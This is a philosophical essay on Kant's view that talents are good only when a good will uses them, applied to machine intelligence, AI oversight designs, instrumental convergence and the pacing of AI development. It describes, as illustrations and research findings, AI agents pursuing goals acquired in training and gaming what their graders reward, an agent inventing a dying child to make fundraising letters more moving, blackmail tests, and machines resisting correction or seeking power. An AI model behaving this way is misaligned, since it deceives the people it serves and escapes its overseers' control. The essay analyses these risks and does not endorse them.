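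Neither the librarian nor the company wanted this. A goal the agent acquired in training directs its intelligence, much as later versions of o3 focused more on what they believed their grader rewarded. The librarian's good will doesn't help, because it no longer governs what the agent does. She or the company may be at fault for failing to check, like the doctor who left the leaflet in his desk. But even if they checked and found nothing, no good will directs the agent's intelligence unless the agent has one itself.

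### Could a machine have a will in Kant's sense?

In the *Groundwork*, Kant defines the will as the ability to act in accordance with the *representation* of laws (4:412), that is, to act on one's own idea of a rule. A lift follows the rule that it mustn't move while its doors are open, but it has no idea of the rule to act on.

*Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022) collects essays on what Kant's philosophy implies about such machines. In one of them, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker argue that robots follow rules blindly, as the lift does. Language models are a harder case because they can state a rule, discuss exceptions to it and cite it as their reason for refusing a request. Whether the stated rule guides them is a further question.

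Benossi and Bernecker rest their case mainly on autonomy, which for Kant means being bound only by laws that one gives oneself. On the interpretation they adopt, a person who didn't invent the moral law can still be autonomous by making it binding on herself. They think a robot can't do this, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them, because what Kant calls "an alien hand" would ultimately direct it.

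But people also learn their first rules from someone else, and Kant believed both that God created human beings and that they are free. Having a maker alone can't rule out autonomy. Benossi and Bernecker also need to show that whatever a machine does with its rules afterwards is still its maker's doing. That is clearly true of the lift, but less clearly so of a system that can criticise its own instructions.

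In another essay in the collection, Dieter Schönecker argues that practical reason can't be artificial, partly because moral obligation requires freedom from natural causes, and the laws of physics determine what a computer does. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because acting by chance isn't determining oneself.

But brains obey the laws of physics too. Kant used his two standpoints to argue that people are still free, so anyone who argues that machines are not free because they obey those laws has to explain why only people can take up the standpoint of freedom.

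Schönecker's other reason might supply the explanation. He argues that human beings recognise the moral law as binding through moral feelings, such as respect, and that computers have no feelings. He supports this with the knowledge argument. Someone who knew every physical fact about pain but had never felt any would still learn something new the first time she burned her hand. Feeling therefore seems to be more than processing information.

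If the argument works, a computer's skill at processing information doesn't prove that it feels anything. But the argument doesn't rule out that a computer feels, because there is the same gap between the physical facts about a brain and what a person feels, and people plainly do feel.

In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) argue that programmers choose a machine's commands to please its users, so the machine's "will" comes from outside. All its rules are what Kant calls hypothetical imperatives, which tell us what to do *if* we want something. Moral rules are categorical, meaning they apply regardless of what we want. Manna and Nath think that even a categorical rule becomes hypothetical once a programmer encodes it to achieve some goal.

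That last step seems mistaken. A programmer can write "never lie" without adding "if you want to please the user", and the programmer's motive for writing a rule isn't part of the rule. But the machine may lack the ability to hold itself to the rule, which is again Benossi and Bernecker's point.

These arguments give good reason to doubt that today's machines have wills in Kant's full sense, but they are far from proving that no machine could have one.

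### Good, evil and zero

A machine with no moral motive seems neither good nor evil. Manna and Nath call the actions of AI systems amoral, or "simply morally unevaluated". Kant allows for this case in a note to the *Religion* (6:22–23), where he represents goodness by the quantity *a*.

Something can fail to be good because it contains nothing that would make it good (0) or because it contains something that works against the good (−*a*). Kant compares this to pleasure (*a*), pain (−*a*), and feeling neither (0).

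He then argues that no human being can score 0. The moral law is a motive in all of us, and it always pulls us towards the good with a force of *a*. So if a person doesn't do what the law requires, he must have made some opposing motive his principle, and that puts him at −*a*. Kant knew that people called this strictness "rigorism", and he took the name as a compliment. He thought moral principles would lose their precision if we allowed a middle ground.

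The argument assumes that the moral law pulls on a being as the horse pulls on the cart. If a being feels no such pull, nothing has to be holding it back, so it can score 0. In the same note, Kant describes a morally indifferent action as one that results merely from the laws of nature and has no relation to the moral law. No command, prohibition or permission applies to it. If Schönecker is right about computers, everything they do fits this description. A machine that destroyed a city to make paperclips would then score 0, just as an earthquake would.

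Manna and Nath illustrate amoral action with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. He is a poor model for the machine because he feels the pull of the moral law, as everyone does. If he obeys it only when doing so is profitable, Kant's scale puts him at −*a*, among people who Kant says obey the letter of the law but not its spirit. A machine without a moral motive might charge the same prices, but it wouldn't be ranking the moral law below profit, because the law wouldn't motivate it at all.

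A machine at 0 isn't wicked, but it still fails the condition in the *Groundwork*. Kant writes there that talents can become extremely evil and harmful if the will that uses them "is not good", and in the note he counts both 0 and −*a* as not good. The machine's intelligence could therefore become extremely harmful, but not evil, since evil requires a principle opposed to the law.

Kant says that talents are good when a good will uses them, so the absence of any will can't make a machine's intelligence good. Someone might object that if the machine has no will, then no will is using its intelligence and Kant's condition doesn't apply. That would be reasonable to say about a chess master's talent while she is asleep, but the librarian's agent is changing due dates, so its intelligence is having effects that no good will has directed.

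### Doing right without a good will

Sanwoolu (2025) agrees that AI systems lack autonomy, free will and a good will, and classes them as agents but not moral agents. She still thinks developers can build them to follow Kant's ethics, because a being can act rightly without understanding why. A small child may always tell the truth only because her parents forbid lying. We also judge how well a sniffer dog does its job without blaming it when it misses drugs. Sanwoolu proposes asking how to make AI "morally constrained" instead of whether it is morally accountable.

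The constraint she has in mind is Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, or maxim. To apply it, a system has to notice which facts matter. For example, a promise to give Toby $5,000 looks binding until we learn that someone extracted it by threats. Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do something equivalent to this kind of judging because they interpret each word in light of the others. They can tell the "lies" in "Speak no lies" from the "lies" in "He lies down".

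She tried the test on Google's Gemini model, asking it for the maxim of Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Its first suggestion was that Harry was willing to waste energy, and it classed this maxim as failing. When she asked for alternatives, it gave three more, each with a verdict. If Harry would use any appliance regardless of its efficiency, his maxim probably failed. If he couldn't afford a better oven, it might pass or fail. If he was using the oven just once while working towards something better, it would probably pass.

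Sanwoolu points out that Gemini argued mainly from bad consequences, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills. It is just as worrying that the same case about a loaf yielded four maxims with different verdicts.

Harry acted on a particular principle, even if he isn't sure what it was. If a machine has no principles of its own, nothing determines which description of its action we should test, and training it to pass the test could just teach it to choose flattering descriptions.

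Sanwoolu's suggested training method, inverse reinforcement learning, has a related weakness. In this method, a system watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. She proposes having it watch a Kantian, but Kant says in the *Religion* that we can observe actions and not maxims. Even over thirty years, the system would get the same data from an accountant who is honest on principle as from one who is honest because lying is stressful.

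McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, criticised an earlier plan to program Kantian principles into machines as logical formulas. He doubted that neural networks could imagine a world in which everyone acted on the same plan. Gemini's answers suggest that this is no longer much of an obstacle. He also pointed out that one proposed principle, which ruled out any plan that conflicted with someone else's, would stop a party guest from taking the last slice of brie. His broader worry is still serious. Kant forbids us to treat people *merely* as means, and it takes moral insight to tell this apart from the ordinary ways people make use of one another.

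Even a perfectly constrained machine would obey only the letter of the moral law, and its obedience wouldn't give it a good will. But if developers constrain the machine because they think it right to do so, and the constraints work, then their good will indirectly governs how the machine uses its intelligence.

This fits what the other Kantians say about responsibility. Manna and Nath want human beings to remain accountable for what machines do. Benossi and Bernecker argue that our duties to humanity limit how we may use robots, even if we owe the robots nothing. For example, they think it would be wrong to send autonomous robots to kill enemy soldiers so that our own soldiers avoid the trauma of killing, because this would disregard the dignity of those killed.

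### Several wills at once

Most AI systems that people use today are between pure tools and independent agents. The developer, the user and the system's own dispositions all help determine what it does.

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to write letters raising money for a hospice that doesn't exist. If the developer has trained the agent to refuse, the developer's good will is enough to prevent the fraud. Now suppose the hospice is real and the man is honest, but the agent has learned to get results by any means and invents a dying child to make the letters more moving. The man and the developer both have good will, but that doesn't prevent this fraud because neither of them controls what the agent writes.

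One good will can therefore stop a bad use if it controls a step the others can't avoid, but it isn't enough to make the use good. When the agent refuses to write the first man's letters, its intelligence does no harm, but it hasn't become good in his hands.

People with good wills also need to know what their work is for if they are to keep it from serving a bad purpose. The Russian influence campaign operated through a front research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI said the local staff were apparently unaware of its purpose. Some of them may have had good wills, but they had no say in what their work was for.

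Adding safeguards helps less if they share the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer's filter stops nine out of ten fraudulent requests, and the model refuses nine out of ten of those that get through. Then only one in a hundred succeeds. But if the same company built both, the model may miss the same requests that the filter misses, and in the worst case one in ten still succeeds.

Kant denied that one person could be partly good and partly evil. The moral law is a single law that covers everything we do, so someone who adopts it as his principle can't also adopt a principle that allows exceptions to it. A developer, a user and a machine don't share a single principle, so what they do together can be partly good and partly evil. The same piece of reasoning may serve a good will and a bad one at once.

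### Two designs

Developers have to decide how much to rely on human control and how much on the machine's own values. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the division's head, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the code aims to keep people in meaningful control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

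THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) explains that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This design would help the librarian, who could stop her agent as soon as she noticed the new due dates. It keeps the machine as close as possible to a tool, so that human wills decide how it uses its intelligence. But Kant's condition requires a *good* will, and he thought that all people tend to put their own happiness first. A human with perfect control over a model could still be a fraudster. Obeying an order to stop is usually safe whoever gives it, but obeying an order to act is not, so a developer who relies on human control also needs rules about which orders a model should refuse.

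In a draft that Reece (2026) quotes, Microsoft starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI". Reece reads the draft as rejecting the idea that AI could ever be humanity's peer. Kant, who thought all rational beings have dignity, could agree only as long as no machine had a will. The premise also concerns whose interests count, and someone whose interests count a great deal can still have a bad will.

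The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also gives human oversight special priority. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to regard them as its own. But during the current period of AI development, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, even if Claude's broader ethical judgment favors doing so. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't lie or sabotage its work to avoid correction. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

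The two companies therefore differ less about who should have the final say than about what other safeguards are needed. Anthropic treats oversight as insurance in case training has given Claude bad values, and good values as insurance in case oversight fails. Good values could help when the user is a fraudster, whether or not Claude has a will in Kant's sense. But the same company provides both safeguards, so they may share some weaknesses.

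If Claude did have a will, its priorities would raise a problem for a Kantian. A good will puts the moral law above everything else, and Anthropic asks Claude to put oversight above its own ethical judgment. The two are compatible if Claude accepts oversight for a moral reason. A new surgeon may stop operating when a senior colleague tells her to because she knows her judgment is unproven and a mistake could kill the patient. Another may stop only because the colleague writes her reference. Anthropic gives Claude reasons of the first kind, but both surgeons behave the same way, so Claude's behavior alone would not show whether it acts on those reasons.

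## Is greater machine intelligence neither good nor bad in itself?

On Kant's view, greater machine intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself, because the worth of a talent depends on the will that uses it. Two people could agree with Kant and still disagree about whether to build a more intelligent machine, because they have different expectations of what it would do.

### Four answers

Suppose a company has just built a highly intelligent machine and hasn't given it anything to do yet. Someone who believes intelligence is good in itself will think the world is already a little better. Someone who believes it is neutral will think nothing of value has changed, and that only the results of using the machine can be good or bad. On the conditional view, the machine's intelligence will be good if a good will governs its use. Someone who believes intelligence is bad unless people make it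 safe will think the company has created a hazard.

Kant holds the conditional view. He calls talents "in some respects good and to be wished for", so he can't think they are neutral. The difference matters most when a talent is used well. If the art conservator uses her sharp eye to repair a painting, someone who thinks talents are neutral will say that the repaired painting is good and her eye was only a tool, while Kant will say that her eye is good too.

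The fourth view sets a different condition from Kant's. If the company locked its machine in a vault with no power supply, the machine would be perfectly safe, and on the fourth view it would no longer be bad. It still wouldn't meet Kant's condition for being good, because no good will would be using its intelligence.

### Is there a duty to build intelligence?

Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents. In one example from the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a man finds he has a talent that practice could make useful for all sorts of purposes, but he is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself. Kant admits that a world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist, but he says the man can't *will* such a world. A rational being, he argues, necessarily wants all his faculties developed because they serve him "for all kinds of possible aims" (4:423).

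Kant classes this as a wide duty, which leaves people some choice about how to fulfil it. A violinist needn't also take up chemistry.

Morality can reasonably require the man in the example to develop a talent that can become extremely evil, because he is also subject to all the other moral requirements, including the requirement to use it with a good will. A company that makes a machine more intelligent can't rely on the machine being bound by these requirements, because a machine without a will in Kant's sense has no duties.

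The duty doesn't extend directly to machines, because it concerns a person's own faculties. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, according to a translator's note, Kant connects it with the end of humanity "in our own person". A data centre isn't part of anyone's person. A programmer may develop her own talents by building AI, but she could also develop them through other work, such as designing railway signals.

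A better Kantian argument for building intelligent machines starts from the duty to help others. Kant's next example is a man who is doing well and sees no reason to help people in hardship. Kant says the man can't will a world in which nobody helps anybody, since he may need help himself one day. If an intelligent machine could find a treatment for a painful disease, this duty would give people a reason to build it. But the reason depends on the machine helping, so it supports building machines that are likely to help, not building intelligent machines as such.

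The duty to develop talents may count against some uses of AI. A student who has a chatbot write all her essays lets her talents rust, much like the idle man.

### Knowledge and achievement

The best case that intelligence is good in itself comes from perfectionists, who believe that certain human excellences are good whether or not anybody enjoys or wants them. Many perfectionists count knowledge and difficult achievements among these excellences. Hurka suggests that both involve a match between a mind and the world. An astronomer who correctly predicts where a comet will be has a belief that matches the world, while an engineer who plans and builds a bridge changes the world to match the plan.

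Hurka adds that many writers rank these matches. They consider knowing a law of physics better than knowing the position of one comet, because the law explains so much else, and carrying out a long, intricate plan better than achieving something simple.

Very intelligent machines should score well on these measures. AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writes that the proof threw mathematics into disarray.

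W. D. Ross argued for the value of knowledge in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He asked readers to compare two universes with equal virtue and pleasure, where the people in one understand far more about the laws of nature. He thought nobody could doubt that this universe was better. G. E. Moore had held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that knowledge has little or no value by itself but adds a great deal of value to larger wholes, such as the enjoyment of a beautiful thing that really exists.

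These arguments are about knowledge and achievement, whereas intelligence is an ability that helps people gain them. Someone with a brilliant mind who spent her whole life asleep would know very little and achieve nothing. Perfectionism therefore supports the value of using intelligence more than the value of having it.

It is also unclear whether the arguments apply to a machine that has no experiences. Hurka describes a strict test for whether something is good in itself: whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. Here, that would be a universe containing only a machine that proves deep theorems and feels nothing. Ross's example doesn't help us judge this universe, because his universes contain people who understand what they know. Moore's doesn't either, because nobody in the machine's universe enjoys anything.

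Perfectionists often appeal to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give a person the illusion of a wonderful life by stimulating the brain. Most people wouldn't want to spend their lives connected to it, which suggests that experience without real knowledge or achievement isn't enough. But this doesn't show that knowledge or achievement would have value without any experience.

A thermometer's reading on an empty planet also matches the world, and hardly anyone would call that valuable. A perfectionist can answer that a thermometer has no mind and explains nothing, while the theorem-proving machine has a rich and organised body of results. That answer is fair if a mind can exist without consciousness. If it can't, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is presumably valuable because mathematicians come to understand it, and the machine's intelligence was a means to their understanding.

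Part of this dispute may be about the meaning of "intrinsically good". Hurka defines the term more loosely, so that something can be intrinsically good even if its goodness depends on its relations to other things. A perfectionist who used this definition could say that knowledge is intrinsically good, but only in a person of good will. Kant could agree that knowledge is good only in such a person, but not that it is intrinsically good.

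### "Intelligence makes everything better"

People outside philosophy sometimes make much bolder claims for intelligence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that "Intelligence makes everything better" and that we should expand it as fully and broadly as we can. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

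His wording suggests he is claiming that intelligence has good effects everywhere, not that it is good in itself. In the sentence before, he calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress", and people value an engine for what it does.

His evidence is that smart people and societies do better than less smart ones on "virtually every metric we can measure". "Virtually every" is weaker than "everything". The comparison also seems to be about people and societies in general, and having more clever people could make a country healthier and richer even if a few of them used their intelligence to poison others.

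Kant doubted that intelligence makes people happier. He observes in the *Groundwork* that people who cultivate their reason in the hope of enjoying life often become less content and end up envying those who live closer to instinct. Like Andreessen, he is generalising from what he has seen around him, and neither gives figures.

Andreessen's view of markets offers a reply to Kant's demand for a good will. He says that markets don't need people to be well intentioned, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. Kant himself thought that a nation of devils could run a decent state. If Andreessen is right, good institutions might replace a good will, at least in producing benefits.

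But the butcher sells good meat because he needs customers and because the law would punish him if he took their money. Kant's devils also needed laws that could coerce them. A machine powerful enough to take what it wanted would have much less reason to trade. Andreessen assumes this won't happen when he writes that "All the machines work for us".

Andreessen accepts that technology causes problems and believes that more technology can solve them. But Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) points out that his manifesto never mentions "unintended consequences", and he lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he calls enemies.

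The World Wars are the obvious counterexample. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* describes how industrial technologies that had raised living standards before 1914 became means of destruction, and traces a widespread pessimism about technology to the wars. It also notes that a few people, including Steven Pinker, have argued that more technology makes us better people. If they are right, that would help Andreessen's case, but only because technology would then improve people's wills as well as their abilities.

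### Is technology neutral?

The second answer, that intelligence is neutral, applies an old view about technology in general. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended that view in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argued that artefacts don't contain values. We won't find a value among a gun's parts, because the values belong to the people who make, buy and fire it.

Langdon Winner had argued against this sort of view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over the parkways of Long Island. Buses couldn't pass under them, and Winner argued that this kept away poor and Black people who depended on public transport. Later writers have disputed parts of the story, but his general point doesn't depend on it. A design can favour some people over others whatever its users intend, since a driver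 with no prejudices still uses a road that buses can't.

Pitt can reply that any prejudice was in Moses, not in the bridges. That may be right, but the bridges still kept buses out after Moses died. Anyone deciding whether to build something needs to know its likely effects, even if it contains no values.

In 1986, the historian Melvin Kranzberg combined the two thoughts in what he called his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technologies often have effects far beyond what their makers intended, and that the same technology can have very different results in different places. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT, which damaged wildlife but saved many people from malaria.

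Bostrom makes a similar point about mechanised looms, which made weaving more efficient but threatened to make the skills of handloom weavers worthless. The weavers may have had good reasons to oppose the looms, even if everyone who bought cloth had good reasons to welcome them. He concludes that whether a technology is good depends on its context and on whose point of view we take.

The neutrality view is harder to defend for intelligent machines than for guns or looms. A gun does nothing until someone uses it, so it is natural to locate all the values in the user. An AI agent, like the librarian's, may act on a goal that nobody chose. Pitt could still say that a goal isn't a value, but a machine that is pursuing a goal isn't neutral in the sense that would reassure people.

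### Neutral in itself, but not in expectation

Even if intelligence has no value in itself, we can expect more of it to make things better or worse. Let *c* be a machine's capability, and let its goals count as +1 if they are good and −1 if they are bad. As in the earlier model, the value of the result is capability multiplied by direction. If the goals are good with probability *p*, the expected value, meaning the average over many such machines, is

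*E* = *c* × *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*) = *c* × (2*p* − 1).

A machine with a capability of 10 and a 90 per cent chance of good goals has an expected value of 8. Suppose the company then doubles the machine's capability to 20, but does it so hastily that the chance of good goals falls to 60 per cent. The expected value is now 4. The more capable machine would do twice as much good if its goals were good, but its expected value is half that of the original.

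The doubling would be worthwhile only if the chance of good goals stayed above 70 per cent. Even raising capability from 10 to 11 is worthwhile only if *p* falls by less than about 3.6 percentage points.

Extra capability is neutral on average only if *p* is exactly 0.5, because the expected value is then zero. Even then, it raises the stakes, since doubling a capability of 10 changes the possible outcomes from 10 and −10 to 20 and −20. If *p* is below 0.5, every increase in capability makes things worse on average.

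So the claim that intelligence is neutral in itself doesn't support indifference to how much of it exists. The formula is limited, because nobody knows *p* for a real machine and many of the goals that worry people most are neither good nor bad. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no ill will toward us.

The expected value of greater machine intelligence depends heavily on whether indifferent goals stay harmless as machines become more capable. Suppose that 30 per cent of machines with a capability of 10 have good goals, 10 per cent have bad goals and 60 per cent have indifferent ones. If the indifferent machines do no harm, their goals score 0 and the expected value is 2. If they do as much harm as the bad ones, the expected value is −4.

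### Why indifferent goals could be dangerous

Bostrom doubts that they would, because he thinks some means are useful for almost any final goal, a claim he calls instrumental convergence. He gives five examples of means that usually help an agent achieve its present final goals: surviving, keeping those goals, improving its own thinking, getting better technology, and acquiring more resources.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could calculate more digits with more computers and more energy to run them. People are made of matter that it could use, and they might try to switch it off. Bostrom thinks that in many situations such a machine would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself.

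A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit a machine's use of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue if no other action served its goal better.

He allows for exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need to be very intelligent itself. Nor does the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock, then digests part of its own brain. Agents that face rivals of similar strength, or that lack the technology to gather resources efficiently, may also find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

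These exceptions help explain why danger increases with capability. A weak pi-calculating machine depends on people for electricity and repairs, so being helpful may be the best way to get more digits, and its good behaviour is then like the butcher's. Bostrom warns that if the machine ever expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour would change at once, with no change in its goal.

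In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests part of this argument mathematically. He treats power roughly as access to possible outcomes and asks what an agent with random goals would choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent pick either of the first two later, and the other leads straight to the third. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, there is a two-in-three chance that its favourite outcome is among the first two, so it will probably prefer to keep both options. With 100 outcomes and a choice that keeps 99 of them open, the chance would be 99 per cent.

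This supports Bostrom, but Tarsney also finds a limit. Often neither of two options gives an agent more power to achieve most goals. Owning a newspaper and owning a shipyard, for example, give different kinds of influence, and we can't predict which an agent will prefer without knowing what it wants. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful for those that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome, no goal could give it a reason to prefer less power.

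Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which real machines may not do. He also doesn't defend the whole argument that advanced AI is catastrophically risky, partly because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to give machines good goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the danger depends on the third claim and that the leading arguments don't establish it.

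He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine could likewise want power but care about people too much to take it from them. Some flaws in a machine's goals also wouldn't make it dangerous. For example, a machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would have imperfect goals but no reason to conquer anybody.

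Thorstad is right that the third claim needs its own argument. But the bank example works because he has other goals that restrain him, and the pi-calculating machine has none. He gives a reason to think real machines may not be like the pi-calculator, but this concerns how common indifferent goals are, not how dangerous they would be.

As evidence, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds.

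This is an encouraging sign of what the model understands, but Anthropic's blackmail tests show that understanding isn't enough to make a model behave well. The older examples of machines with badly specified goals are less reassuring than Thorstad suggests. One agent that had to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Thorstad is probably right that a modern language model wouldn't make that mistake through ignorance, but the experiments with o3 suggest that models can go wrong for other reasons too.

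### Which to secure first

If indifferent goals become more dangerous as capability grows, it matters whether developers secure good goals before or after they increase capability. Suppose a company has a machine with a capability of 10 and a 60 per cent chance of good goals, for an expected value of 2. It plans to raise capability to 20 and the chance of good goals to 90 per cent, for an expected value of 16.

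If it improves the goals first, it passes through a stage where a machine of capability 10 has a 10 per cent chance of having bad goals, which gives an expected value of 8. If it increases capability first, it passes through a stage where a machine of capability 20 has a 40 per cent chance of having bad goals, which gives an expected value of 4.

The two routes end with the same result only if the company can still correct the machine at the halfway stage. Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals suggests that a sufficiently capable machine might resist correction. If it succeeded, the company could not improve the machine's goals, and the chance that they were good would stay at 60 per cent. Improving the goals first avoids this problem, because the company corrects the machine while it is still weak.

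This is a strong reason for securing good goals first, but it isn't decisive in every case. More capable machines can help with safety research, as the automated agents that reduced ten kinds of misconduct did. Some problems may also appear only in highly capable machines, so developers may not be able to solve all of them in advance. Waiting can also do harm. If a machine could cure a disease, people will die of it while the company tests the machine's goals.

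Andreessen even calls slowing AI down a form of murder, because it would prevent AI from saving lives. He leaves out the lives a bad machine would take. In the example, moving immediately to a capability of 20 would double the expected value from 2 to 4, but raising the chance of good goals from 60 to 65 per cent before increasing capability would make it 6. A delay that achieved this improvement would be worthwhile if the waiting reduced the expected value by less than 2.

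### How fast should capability grow?

The order in which developers secure capability and good goals became a public issue in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies, including his own, should slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

In November, Amodei (2026) described AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as capable of great good and great ill, "much like the human mind itself". Kant says something similar about talents. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how societies govern it. In terms of the formula, he believes developers can raise *p*.

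He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

Anthropic's own commitment is shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, and that it has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Fixing them should make it harder for outsiders to steal or misuse a model, but it doesn't improve the model's goals. He said the extra time was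 also for improving "the quality of its alignment", which concerns those goals.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation of models absurdly short. He compares the AI industry to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car rather than just slow down a little. He calculates that if it takes six more generations before nobody can control the models, the waits would give humanity 84 extra days.

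By the same arithmetic, Amodei's recommended waits would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström assumes that a delay only postpones disaster, which would be true if nobody used the time to make the next model safer. If they did, the delay could also make disaster less likely. Two weeks seems unlikely to be enough for much safety work, especially since the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

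Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Suppose a careful company's machine has a 70 per cent chance of good goals and its rival's has a 60 per cent chance. If the careful company stops on its own, the most capable machine will probably be the rival's. But Amodei admits that a careful company at the front makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also complains that Amodei does not really argue for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

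This is their main disagreement. Someone who thinks *p* is low and that nobody knows how to raise it has good reason to want a stop, while someone who thinks developers can raise it with a few more months of work has good reason to prefer a slower pace. Neither position requires believing that intelligence is good or bad in itself.

Other critics object to who would set the pace or to the drawbacks of setting it. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection, since the proposed rules would also apply to Anthropic.

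David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't. A rule that applied only above some level of capability would partly answer this objection, because less is usually at stake with less capable machines. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

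OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes a second principle from the proposal, that companies should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new threshold of capability. He thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits, and he has a point, because the limits depend on who decides what counts as sufficient.

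The expected-value formula gives a rough idea of how much companies would have to demonstrate. So far it has treated the harm from bad goals as no larger than the benefit from good ones. If the harm is *k* times as large, the expected value becomes

*E* = *c* × (*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, a 51 per cent chance of good goals is just enough. If *k* is 9, the chance has to be above 90 per cent, and if *k* is 99, it has to be above 99 per cent. Someone who expects bad goals in a very capable machine to be catastrophic may therefore agree with Kant that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself, and still decide to treat each new machine as bad until its makers have shown that it is safe.
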